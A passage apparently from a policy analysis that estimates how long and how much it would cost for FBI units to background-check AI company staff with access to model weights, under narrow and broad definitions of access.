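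The table also leaves out new recruits. If each company's yearly hiring equals 30 percent of its covered staff, the broad definition adds 6,000 applicants a year, or 500 a month. Recruits would then take up all of the smaller FBI unit's capacity, and it would never clear the existing staff. The larger unit would need about 29 months to clear them. Under the narrow definition, recruits would add only about a week to the smaller unit's time.

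Interviews would add much more to the cost than the fee does. Assume a full investigation takes 40 hours of an investigator's time and costs $5,000, roughly what the government charges its own agencies for a Top Secret investigation. At 1,600 working hours a year, vetting the narrow group would occupy about 38 investigators for a year and cost $7.5 million. Vetting the broad group would occupy 500 investigators and cost $100 million. Companies that spend billions on AI could easily afford that, but the government would struggle to find 500 spare investigators.

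The share of foreign nationals does not affect the basic fee or the number of checks, because everyone gets the same check. It does affect how many investigators are needed if lives spent abroad take longer to investigate. If 40 percent of the broad group are foreign nationals and each takes 20 extra hours, the group would need another 100 investigators for a year. That number would fall to about 63 if the share were 25 percent and rise to 150 if it were 60 percent.

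The least certain assumption is that 300 people per company can reach the weights. If the true number is 100, the slower FBI unit could clear everyone covered by the narrow definition in a month. If it is 1,000, that definition covers 5,000 people, and clearing them would take ten months. A company that cut its own number from 1,000 to 100 before the law took effect would save the government more time than any drafting choice above except the choice between a narrow and a broad definition of access.
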